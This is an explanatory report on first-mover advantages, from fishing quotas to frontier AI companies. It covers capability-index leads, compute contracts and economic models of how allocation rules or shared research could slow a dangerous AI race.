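A limit on the total catch can protect fish without slowing the people who catch them. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes, and each catches 10 tonnes a day. They reach the limit in ten days, with 100 tonnes each. If one owner buys a bigger boat that catches 20 tonnes a day, the season ends after about nine days and that owner lands 182 tonnes. The others have a reason to do the same. Once all ten have bigger boats, the season lasts five days and each owner again lands 100 tonnes, despite having paid for a bigger boat.

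An individual fishing quota gives each boat owner the right to a fixed share of the total catch limit, such as 100 of 1,000 tonnes. A bigger boat then brings in no more fish, and an owner who waits for better weather doesn't lose any to a rival. A head start is worth nothing because an owner's share no longer depends on when the others fish. Economists call such systems catch shares.

The halibut fishery off Alaska is the best-known case. Managers limited the total catch but let boats fish until the fleet reached it. By the early 1990s, the main areas opened for only two or three days a year, often for 24 hours at a time. Crews went out even in dangerous weather because missing one opening could cost them much of the year's income. Most of the catch arrived at once, so processors had to freeze it. In 1995 managers introduced individual quotas, and the season grew to about eight months. Crews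 could choose safer days, and shops could sell fresh halibut for most of the year.

A single case could be an exception, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested the idea on 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, including those for Alaskan sablefish and Gulf of Mexico red snapper. They matched each with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the catch was spread over the year before and after the change. The matching helped separate the effect of catch shares from changes in weather, fuel prices or demand. In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, they reported strong evidence that catch shares lengthened seasons on average.

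The results varied between fisheries. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach and colleagues explain that some showed no clear change because earlier rules had already lengthened their seasons. In a few, the season became shorter after the reform. These were mostly fisheries for low-value species, in places where the same boats caught several kinds of fish. Crews seem to have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones, so a shorter season didn't always mean that boats were racing each other.

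The study measured when people caught fish, not what they spent on boats. It also left out fisheries without monthly records, such as Alaskan crab, and those run by states, such as Alaskan salmon. Longer seasons are good evidence that crews raced less, but they don't show how much money or how many lives the quotas saved.

### Who received the quotas

A quota ends the race for fish by setting in advance who may catch them, so people compete for the quotas instead. In the halibut fishery, managers gave quotas for free to people who had owned or leased boats, based on how much those boats had caught between 1984 and 1990. Hired crew received nothing, although many had done the same dangerous work for years. Anyone who wanted to start fishing later had to buy or inherit a quota, or work for someone who had one.

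Basing quotas on past catches can also start a new race. If owners expect managers to count next year's catch, each has a reason to fish as hard as possible that year. In the ten-boat example, a boat that lands 182 tonnes in a single qualifying year could receive 18 percent of the catch for decades. Alaska's managers avoided much of this by choosing years that had already passed when they approved the plan. That favoured established owners, but nobody could increase their share by fishing harder after the vote.

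When owners can sell quotas, some sell and leave. By the end of the 1990s, the number of boats landing Alaskan halibut had fallen to less than half its level before the reform. Part of this drop was intended, because a fleet with eight months to fish needs fewer boats than one with two days. But fewer boats also mean fewer jobs, and small ports can lose both when local owners sell their quotas to people elsewhere. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cost savings economists credit to catch shares come from this consolidation, which may not benefit the whole fishing community.

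Alaska's managers limited how much quota one person could hold and usually required new owners of halibut quota to be on board when their fish were caught. These rules slowed the concentration of ownership, but they stopped some owners from combining quotas on the cheapest boats. An auction would have let crew members and newcomers bid from the beginning, but boat owners, like broadcasters, had a strong reason to prefer free rights.

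### What each rule needs to work

| | Batches on an exchange | Same-day drug filing | Fishing quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the authority counts | Identical shares | Complete applications | Weight of each species landed |
| Who controls entry | Each exchange, for its own trades | The FDA, for the whole country | The fishery's managers, in their waters |
| Head starts that stop mattering | Most of those far shorter than a tenth of a second | Those within the first day | Those within the fishing season |
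| What people still compete for | A better price, or speed on other exchanges | Being ready on the first day, then quick approval | Buying quotas, or qualifying for free ones |

The authority needs something it can count and check. One share in a company is the same as another. Fishery managers can weigh a halibut when a boat lands it, but if they count only what boats bring ashore, a crew can throw back small fish and use its quota on larger ones that sell for more. Drug applications are harder to check, because a company might file an incomplete one to secure its place and finish it later. The FDA therefore counts an application as first only if it is complete enough to review.

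A rule also has to cover enough of the ways to win the prize. A generic company can't sell its drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it gains nothing by avoiding the queue. But a trader who dislikes one exchange's batch auctions can use another exchange. Quotas for a fish that swims between two countries' waters work poorly if only one country enforces them, because the other country's boats can catch the fish left behind. A compute quota for AI companies would have the same weakness if some countries with large data centres stayed outside it.

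The length of the window matters most when nobody knows when the prize will appear. Suppose the authority groups arrivals into one-year periods, and one company is typically three months ahead of its rival. If they could finish at any point in the year, the lead would still matter about one time in four, when it puts them in different periods, and the average arrival would have to wait six months. With a three-month window, the leader would always be one period ahead, so batching would hardly reduce the value of the lead.

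Stock traders' leads are unusually short. A window of a tenth of a second is at least 10,000 times longer than the usual winning margin in London, but too short for most investors to notice. Drug companies could wait for a fixed day because the law already prevented them from filing earlier. With a common release date for AI models, companies might finish months apart, and a window long enough to make most leads worthless would also keep useful products from customers for months.

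## What does a frontier AI company gain by being first?

A company that finishes a model three months before its rivals can sell it for three months without an equal competitor. That gain alone is modest by the industry's standards. If a company with $17 billion in quarterly sales sells a tenth more while it is ahead, a three-month lead adds $1.7 billion in sales and an eight-day lead adds about $150 million. A head start is worth far more if it gives the company something it keeps after rivals catch up, such as loyal customers, scarce chips or a faster way of doing research.

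People inside the companies believe the stakes are high. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledge that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is good evidence that employees fear falling behind. That is different from wanting to be first, because a company might lose most of its business by being a year late but hardly any by being a week late.

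### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one capability index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows which company held the record.

| Company | Took the record | Lost the record | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
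| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | September 2026 | about 100 |

OpenAI needed several models for each of its long spells holding the record. Between April 2025 and June 2026, no model kept the record for more than 61 days, whereas GPT-4 had kept it for almost a year after March 2023. Some leads were also too small to be sure of. Claude Fable 5 took the record for Anthropic in June 2026 by less than one point, and the margin of error on each score was about three points either way.

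OpenAI regained first place in September with GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had caught up by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the old record (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November issue). Five points is about four months of progress at the usual pace. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two as the top models on the index. OpenAI can't have built its model in eight days. The companies were probably developing their models at the same time, so the release dates are little evidence of who was ahead in development.

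Customers gained quickly from this competition. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price of $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. OpenAI then charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 percent less than for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that a smaller new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, so customers could buy September's best performance for far less in November.

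Different companies can also lead at different tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it set a record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern across 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

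So far, an AI company that takes first place has had to win it again every couple of months, unlike settlers, who kept the land they claimed.

### Competing with a free model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it works, so anyone with enough computers can run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. The lag varies by task, and Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months.

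These figures show how long ago the leaders were as good as the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is not how long a follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take almost seven months, and the leaders would have improved further by then.

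The lag helps explain why companies fear falling behind even though the leader changes so often. A company that is eight days late has a product as good as the leader's, but one that is six months late may be selling something that customers can download for free and run at cost. Much of the pressure to hurry may therefore come from the threat of losing the whole business, and that threat would remain even if being first earned nothing extra.

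### Customers and revenue

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people join, as with the telephone. Without network effects, a company that attracts customers early is less able to keep them. Switching still takes work, since a business may have built its software around one model and tested it for months. But companies have been losing and gaining customers quickly.

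OpenAI's lead in general capability did not stop Anthropic from taking a growing share of the two companies' revenue. OpenAI held the record on the capability index for all but 39 days between September 2024 and June 2026. From the start of 2024 to August 2026, the companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion to $105 billion, and Anthropic, which began far behind OpenAI in revenue, almost caught up.

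Anthropic's growth did not speed up when it took the lead either. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports, from a securities filing, that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had grown by about 144 percent in the second quarter, which was mostly over before Fable 5 took the record. It grew by 47 percent in the third, when Anthropic led for most of the time. Doubling revenue gets harder as a company grows, so the slowdown is weak evidence that leading does nothing, but it shows that other things affected growth more than leading did.

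Coding was probably one task in which a lead was valuable. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) put annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at $2.5 billion early in the year, and business subscriptions had quadrupled since 1 January. A lead in a task that companies pay a lot for may be worth more than a lead on an index. These figures can't separate the value of being early from the value of being better.

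Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days, which is too short to tell how they affected sales. Google also sells its models alongside search and cloud services, which makes its AI revenue hard to compare.

Chinese companies are the best evidence that a longer delay reduces revenue. Their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six largest earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Lower prices in China, foreign customers' distrust, and a shortage of chips could explain part of the difference.

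### Investors, staff and data

A lead may be worth more to investors than to customers. PitchBook valued OpenAI at $840 billion, or 42 times its yearly revenue, after a $110 billion funding round. That multiple was 55 percent higher than Anthropic's, although PitchBook rated Anthropic's revenue as higher quality. OpenAI held the record on the index at the time, but it was also the larger company, so the premium may have had little to do with its lead. A company that can raise capital cheaply can buy more chips, which could lengthen a short lead.

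The evidence is mixed on whether being first gives a company an advantage in staff and data. A successful company can attract researchers, but rivals can hire them away, and they take what they know with them. Early deployment shows a company how people use its model, but it also lets rivals start copying it. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Fast Company Middle East describes one user who allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked.

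### No finish line

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, wrote mainly about the supposed race between the United States and China, but most of their argument also applies to companies. Unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when someone landed there, AI development has no point at which someone wins for good, because a better model soon follows each one.

Their second point is that a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, because its knowledge spreads to them. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, so rivals knew where to put their effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model,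 R1, four months later.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes the same pattern as a cycle in which a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

The argument is strong for methods but weaker for equipment. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because rivals could not easily copy the factories and manufacturing skill. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and employees changing jobs. But a company also needs computers to use what it has copied. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a leader has ten times as many chips, a rival that learns its methods still can't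 run nearly as many experiments.

### Do capacity contracts shut rivals out?

Chips and data centres take time to build, so companies reserve them years ahead. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, $895 billion would last 22 years. But Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year, and if that continued, the company would spend the full amount in about two and a half years. The commitments are therefore very large for Anthropic's current business, but not for the growth it expects.

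Reserving computing capacity early seems to save money. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss in the same quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that had reserved enough capacity beforehand would have avoided some of that cost.

A cheaper supply is an advantage, but it doesn't keep competitors out on its own. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, if a company reserves an amount equal to a tenth of this year's sales, the same amount will be 4 percent of next year's sales and 1.6 percent of the following year's. The company has to keep buying to hold its share. New suppliers also appear. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026.

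Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier models, so a rival with enough money can outbid other users for it. Anthropic shows that a late buyer could do this, because it spent only $433 million on compute in 2023 and has increased its spending faster than OpenAI since then.

That may become harder. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while chip supply is growing only 2.5-fold. Spending is not the same as computing power, but if both companies continue at these rates, they will have to take capacity from other users, or the industry, which already invests almost $1 trillion a year, will have to build faster. In the spring, demand for AI output was also growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

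The effect on rivals depends on what a contract covers. A promise to rent a data centre for ten years can help the builder borrow money for it, which adds capacity that would not otherwise exist, but a contract for chips from a factory already running at its limit takes them from another buyer. So far, long-term contracts have not shut out the largest companies. A shortage would favour companies that had already signed contracts, and smaller companies would suffer first.

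Unlike the early places in grid queues, which are free options, these contracts may require a company to pay for what it reserved even if demand is lower than expected. That discourages speculation, but a company that expects a shortage still has a reason to sign before its rivals.

### When models do the research

The best argument for a lasting advantage is that AI companies can use their models to build better ones. A company that is slightly ahead would have better research tools, which could help it make the next model sooner. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement.

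Arbel and Tokson doubt that being first to build models that improve themselves would secure a lead. Improvements usually become harder to find, and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. They argue that unless the returns were exponential, rivals would catch up soon after their own models began improving themselves.

A simple model gives a slightly different answer. Suppose two companies have the same resources, and each one's progress depends only on how good its own AI models are. A follower that starts three months behind then goes through the same stages as the leader and stays three months behind. The table shows what a three-month lead amounts to at different rates of progress.

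| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
| --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

In this model, faster research makes each month of the lead more valuable but does not make the lead longer. The follower does not catch up unless it copies the leader or progress slows. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses its temporary advantage to gain something else, such as most of the available chips.

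Secrecy could help the leader do that. Arbel and Tokson's examples of leaks mostly begin with a publication or a release, but a company can use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Axios reports that Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. Rivals can't distil a model without access to it, and a public index doesn't count unreleased models.

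Companies use their models for research. By June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI reports that by the autumn, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, models that write and run programs on their own, was doubling roughly every month. Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reports that an OpenAI leader called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. None of this shows how much faster the companies make discoveries, because more code does not always mean better research.

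Direct tests give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If choosing experiments were the only limit on progress, a company three months ahead would get about twice as much from each research chip as its rival.

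Other work suggests it isn't the only limit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch's work, from graphic design to planning research. The two best scored 65 percent. They did well on coding and data analysis but struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results, almost the opposite of what Jaffe and Sherburn found. Their tasks left more of the problem for the model to define, which may explain the difference. In November, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still did not meet Epoch's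 standard for employees.

Models already speed up parts of AI research, but nobody has shown that this has lengthened a company's lead. The near-tie in November is evidence against a large effect so far, at least among released models. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because a capability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

### Military and strategic advantage

The US government promised in its 2025 AI action plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". Arbel and Tokson reply that military leads are usually temporary, and that a country could make one permanent only by disabling its rival. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, likewise suggests that a first-mover advantage may be shorter-lived in AI than in the space race.

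A temporary lead can still matter in fields such as cybersecurity, where six months is long enough to break into a rival's networks or repair one's own. The benefit would go mainly to a government, but a company would gain public contracts and perhaps political support, since officials who fear losing to China are less willing to slow the company down.

### What an allocation rule can reach

An allocation rule can remove part of the first-mover payoff only if some authority hands out that part or decides when companies may use it. Only some parts meet this condition.

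| Payoff from being first | Can an allocation rule reach it? |
| --- | --- |
| Extra sales during the lead | Yes, if an authority controls release dates |
| Customers who stay because switching is costly | Partly, by letting rivals arrive before customers commit |
| Better terms from investors | Only indirectly, by making first place less valuable |
| Experienced staff and knowledge of methods | No, these come from doing the work |
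| Chips, data centres and power | Yes, where an authority can limit or assign them |
| Faster research with the company's own models | Only by limiting compute or internal use |
| Government contracts | Yes, because the government chooses when and from whom to buy |

Competition already limits the extra sales a company gains by being first, since rivals have matched most leads within weeks or months. A rule aimed at those sales would therefore remove a fairly small gain, and companies would still fear falling behind open-weight models. Claims on compute are easier to count than the extra sales, and they last longer.

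Using a new model for internal research is the gain from being first that allocation rules would find hardest to remove, and it could become the most valuable. A rule that delayed only public releases might increase its value, because the leader could use the model for research throughout the delay while its rivals had no released model to copy.

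## How much would AI companies slow down if arriving first won nothing?

The estimates come from mathematical models, because nobody has tried removing the first-mover payoff from the AI industry. Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build artificial intelligence. Polborn (2025) explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that a team in this model that takes more precautions lowers the risk of catastrophe but also its own chance of finishing first. The race ends when one team succeeds, and only that team's precautions affect the risk.

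Gan models a similar race. In the main scenario, three companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a lottery awarded the prize for commercial leadership, they would take 55 months and the chance would fall to 12 percent. These figures are scenario outputs, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce them.

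### What a month of head start buys

The scenario covers a "takeoff period" that begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company picks a constant share of its compute for research on stronger models, and a company that picks a larger share reaches the end of the period sooner. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent of compute, and customers get the rest.

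Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ is the contest sensitivity. At κ = 0 the multiplier is 1, so every company has the same chance of winning. Gan's value is 0.075, so a month improves the odds by about 8 percent and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other would win 55 percent of the time instead of a third. An eight-day lead, like Anthropic's in November, would improve its odds by only 2 percent.

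Each of the N companies keeps a value B whether or not it wins the prize Π. The prize share π is therefore Π/(Π + NB). Gan assumes three companies and a prize three times as large as B, so π is one half.

A catastrophe at any company destroys all of this value for everyone. Delay reduces the danger because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. But delay also prolongs exposure to existing models. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period). V is positive only if safety research works well enough. If the companies learned nothing from it, V would be negative in this scenario, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

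### When a company will wait

Suppose B is 100 and the prize is 300. Three evenly matched companies each expect 200, their own 100 plus a one-in-three chance of the prize. One of them considers arriving a month later than planned.

A company that expects to earn 200 would lose 0.5 by delaying a month, because money that arrives later is worth less (at a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month). It would lose another 4.9, or about 2.5 percent of the 200, because its chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. In general, this second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N as a share of what the company expects to earn.

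In return, the company would make a catastrophe less likely. But its own models produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. It will accept the month if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a racing company:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Gan calls this the racing hurdle.

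Under a common rule, all three companies arrive a month later. Nobody's chance of winning changes, and the hazard falls by the full V. The companies as a group therefore accept the delay if V ≥ r, a hurdle of only 0.25 percent. The contest to arrive first accounts for 7.5 points of the difference between the two hurdles. The other 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

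The racing companies stop slowing down when V has fallen to 8.3 percent. If all three then waited another month, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 73 percent. Each would lose a quarter of one percent of its expected value to the delay but would gain overall. They don't wait because no company gains by waiting alone.

### From 18 months to 55

The table shows what happens as the reward for speed changes. The last two rows show the effect of a common rule, with and then without a limit on how much delay it may cause.

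| Scenario with three companies | Compute used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest twice as sensitive to a head start | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Main scenario, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the contest sensitivity or half the prize share | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Lottery (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
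| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving κ has the same effect as halving π because only their product appears in the hurdle. A rule that makes early arrival less decisive can therefore do as much as one that makes the prize smaller. Either halving would reduce the danger about as much as a common rule that delayed everyone by a year. In this scenario, a policy could be worthwhile without eliminating the prize.

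In the slowest cases, the shares of compute are so small that research would almost stop at first. Research speeds up later because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, so 0.06 percent of the final amount is more than a company's entire compute at the start.

The lottery result probably overstates how far companies would slow down, because a company in the model keeps its B however late it arrives. A real company would still fear losing its existing business to free open-weight models. Gan also leaves out what companies earn from customers before they arrive.

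Another simplification is that companies can't choose how much to spend on safety. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Because the models are safer, the racing companies raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit the pace.

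### Slowing down alone

If one company alone adopted the common rule's research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three companies followed the rule. If one company made a milder promise, limiting research to 10 percent of its compute, the reduction would be 30 percent of what it would be if all three had the same limit.

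When one company almost stops, the other two respond only modestly, cutting their research from 50 to 35 percent. Each now expects to win about half the time instead of a third, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a month's lead raises its chance of winning by a slightly smaller proportion. If the prize were less than three times B, a small slowdown by one company would make the other two speed up.

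A voluntary pledge by all three would not last in Gan's model either, because each company would want to speed up again once they had slowed to the common rule's pace. At that pace, an extra month of delay would be worth only 0.25 percent to the group, far below the 8.3 percent a company needs before it will wait by itself.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that companies would also slow to the common rule's pace if each published all its capability research immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so sharing would remove the contest, and it would also remove the hazard externality. When the three companies work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the extra danger. When they share everything, its research moves all three forward together. If it supplies a third of the research, speeding up brings the common arrival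 date forward a third as much as if all three had sped up, and adds a third as much danger. It therefore weighs earlier arrival against danger as the group would.

This result is surprising, since publication normally helps followers catch up. It depends on the model's assumption that three companies that share their findings arrive on the same date as three that each spend the same amount in secret. Real companies that shared their findings would avoid repeating each other's experiments and would probably arrive sooner.

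Companies would also have to publish all their findings without delay. A company that published three months late would have a three-month head start, which would bring back part of the contest, and research it never published would give it a private lead. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, would also read whatever it did publish.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

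Moving from the race to a common rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. Ending the contest alone accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the drop, if it is the first change made.

Suppose instead that each company first had to count all the danger its own research adds, perhaps because a court would make it pay. The companies would still compete for the prize, but the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent. Ending the contest would then remove only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the total. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest accounts for 65 percent of the total.

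Gan repeats the exercise assuming a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is one group of forecasters' estimate of the risk that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a month at racing speed | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the hurdle from discounting and the hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Compute used for research without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
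| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's part of the gap, average | 65% | 44% |

The contest matters less when the risk is lower because companies have less reason to wait, with or without a prize. A month of delay prevents about a fifth as much harm, while the cost of waiting for their money stays the same. Gan still assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, so the contest has to account for only about 1 point of the hurdle instead of 7.5. In this version, a year's lead multiplies a company's odds by only about 1.1, so ending the contest changes less.

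This also shows how much the main result depends on Gan's method. Gan assumed that companies race at 50 percent, calculated how strong a contest would make them do so, and then removed the contest. Nobody measured the contest sensitivity. If companies hurry for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is small or that their own model would be safer than a rival's, the method wrongly attributes that haste to the contest.

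### Where the calibration fails

In Gan's model, when the assumed risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push companies past the 50 percent research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so a fair comparison would use a higher number. Still, for someone who thinks the risk is that low, the model does not support the claim that the prize drives the race.

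The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Fitting the same total risk into less time makes each month of exposure more dangerous, so delay helps less. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals put half their compute into research would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as possible than to match them, so Gan can't find a contest strength that keeps all three at 50 percent. The prize still matters. If κ stays at 0.075, the companies race as fast as the model allows, and ending the contest still closes 91 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first.

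### Companies that react to each other

Companies in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it, so none can punish a rival for breaking a promise, which is partly why pledges fail. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace g, between zero and the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle. "Racing" means developing at top speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

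A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, each company's profit grows at α − β. Racing adds 1 − g to their speed, so it adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth. The companies compare this with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate, the effective hazard.

In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The results then depend on where the effective hazard falls:

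| Effective hazard | What can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5, or (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1, or (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

When the danger is low, the companies race because the extra profit is worth the risk to them, though it may not be worth it to anyone else. When the danger is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At levels in between, both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns about 1.5 percent less than one that never slowed, which is enough to keep both companies racing.

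Suppose a rule removed the reward for being ahead by reducing β to zero, and lowered α by the same amount so that profits still grew at 1 when both companies advanced together. Both cutoffs would then be 0.5, and the middle case would disappear. At a hazard of 0.9, fear of each other could no longer keep the companies in a race that neither wants. At a hazard of 0.4, they would still race, because both would still be willing to take the risk for the profit.

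### Hidden progress

Pacing depends on each company seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. If that lag is six months and safety advances at half the top speed, a company that secretly starts racing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. By then the rival can no longer erase the lead by racing. Whatever the lag, pacing fails in the low-risk case and survives when risk is high enough. In between, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who could report on unreleased models would shorten the lag, while a rule that only delayed public releases could lengthen it.

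Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Racing to Ruin*, a paper from two months earlier. They assume two companies develop AI at full speed until each decides to stop for good, and that the danger comes from developing a stronger model rather than from using it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where neither would gain from going further, even if its rival's technology stayed frozen.

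If news that one company has stopped travels too slowly, however, both can keep racing indefinitely, which makes disaster certain eventually. The company that stops first earns less as its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival finds out, so neither is willing to stop first. When news travels faster, both companies stop at some point, but each wants the other to stop first.

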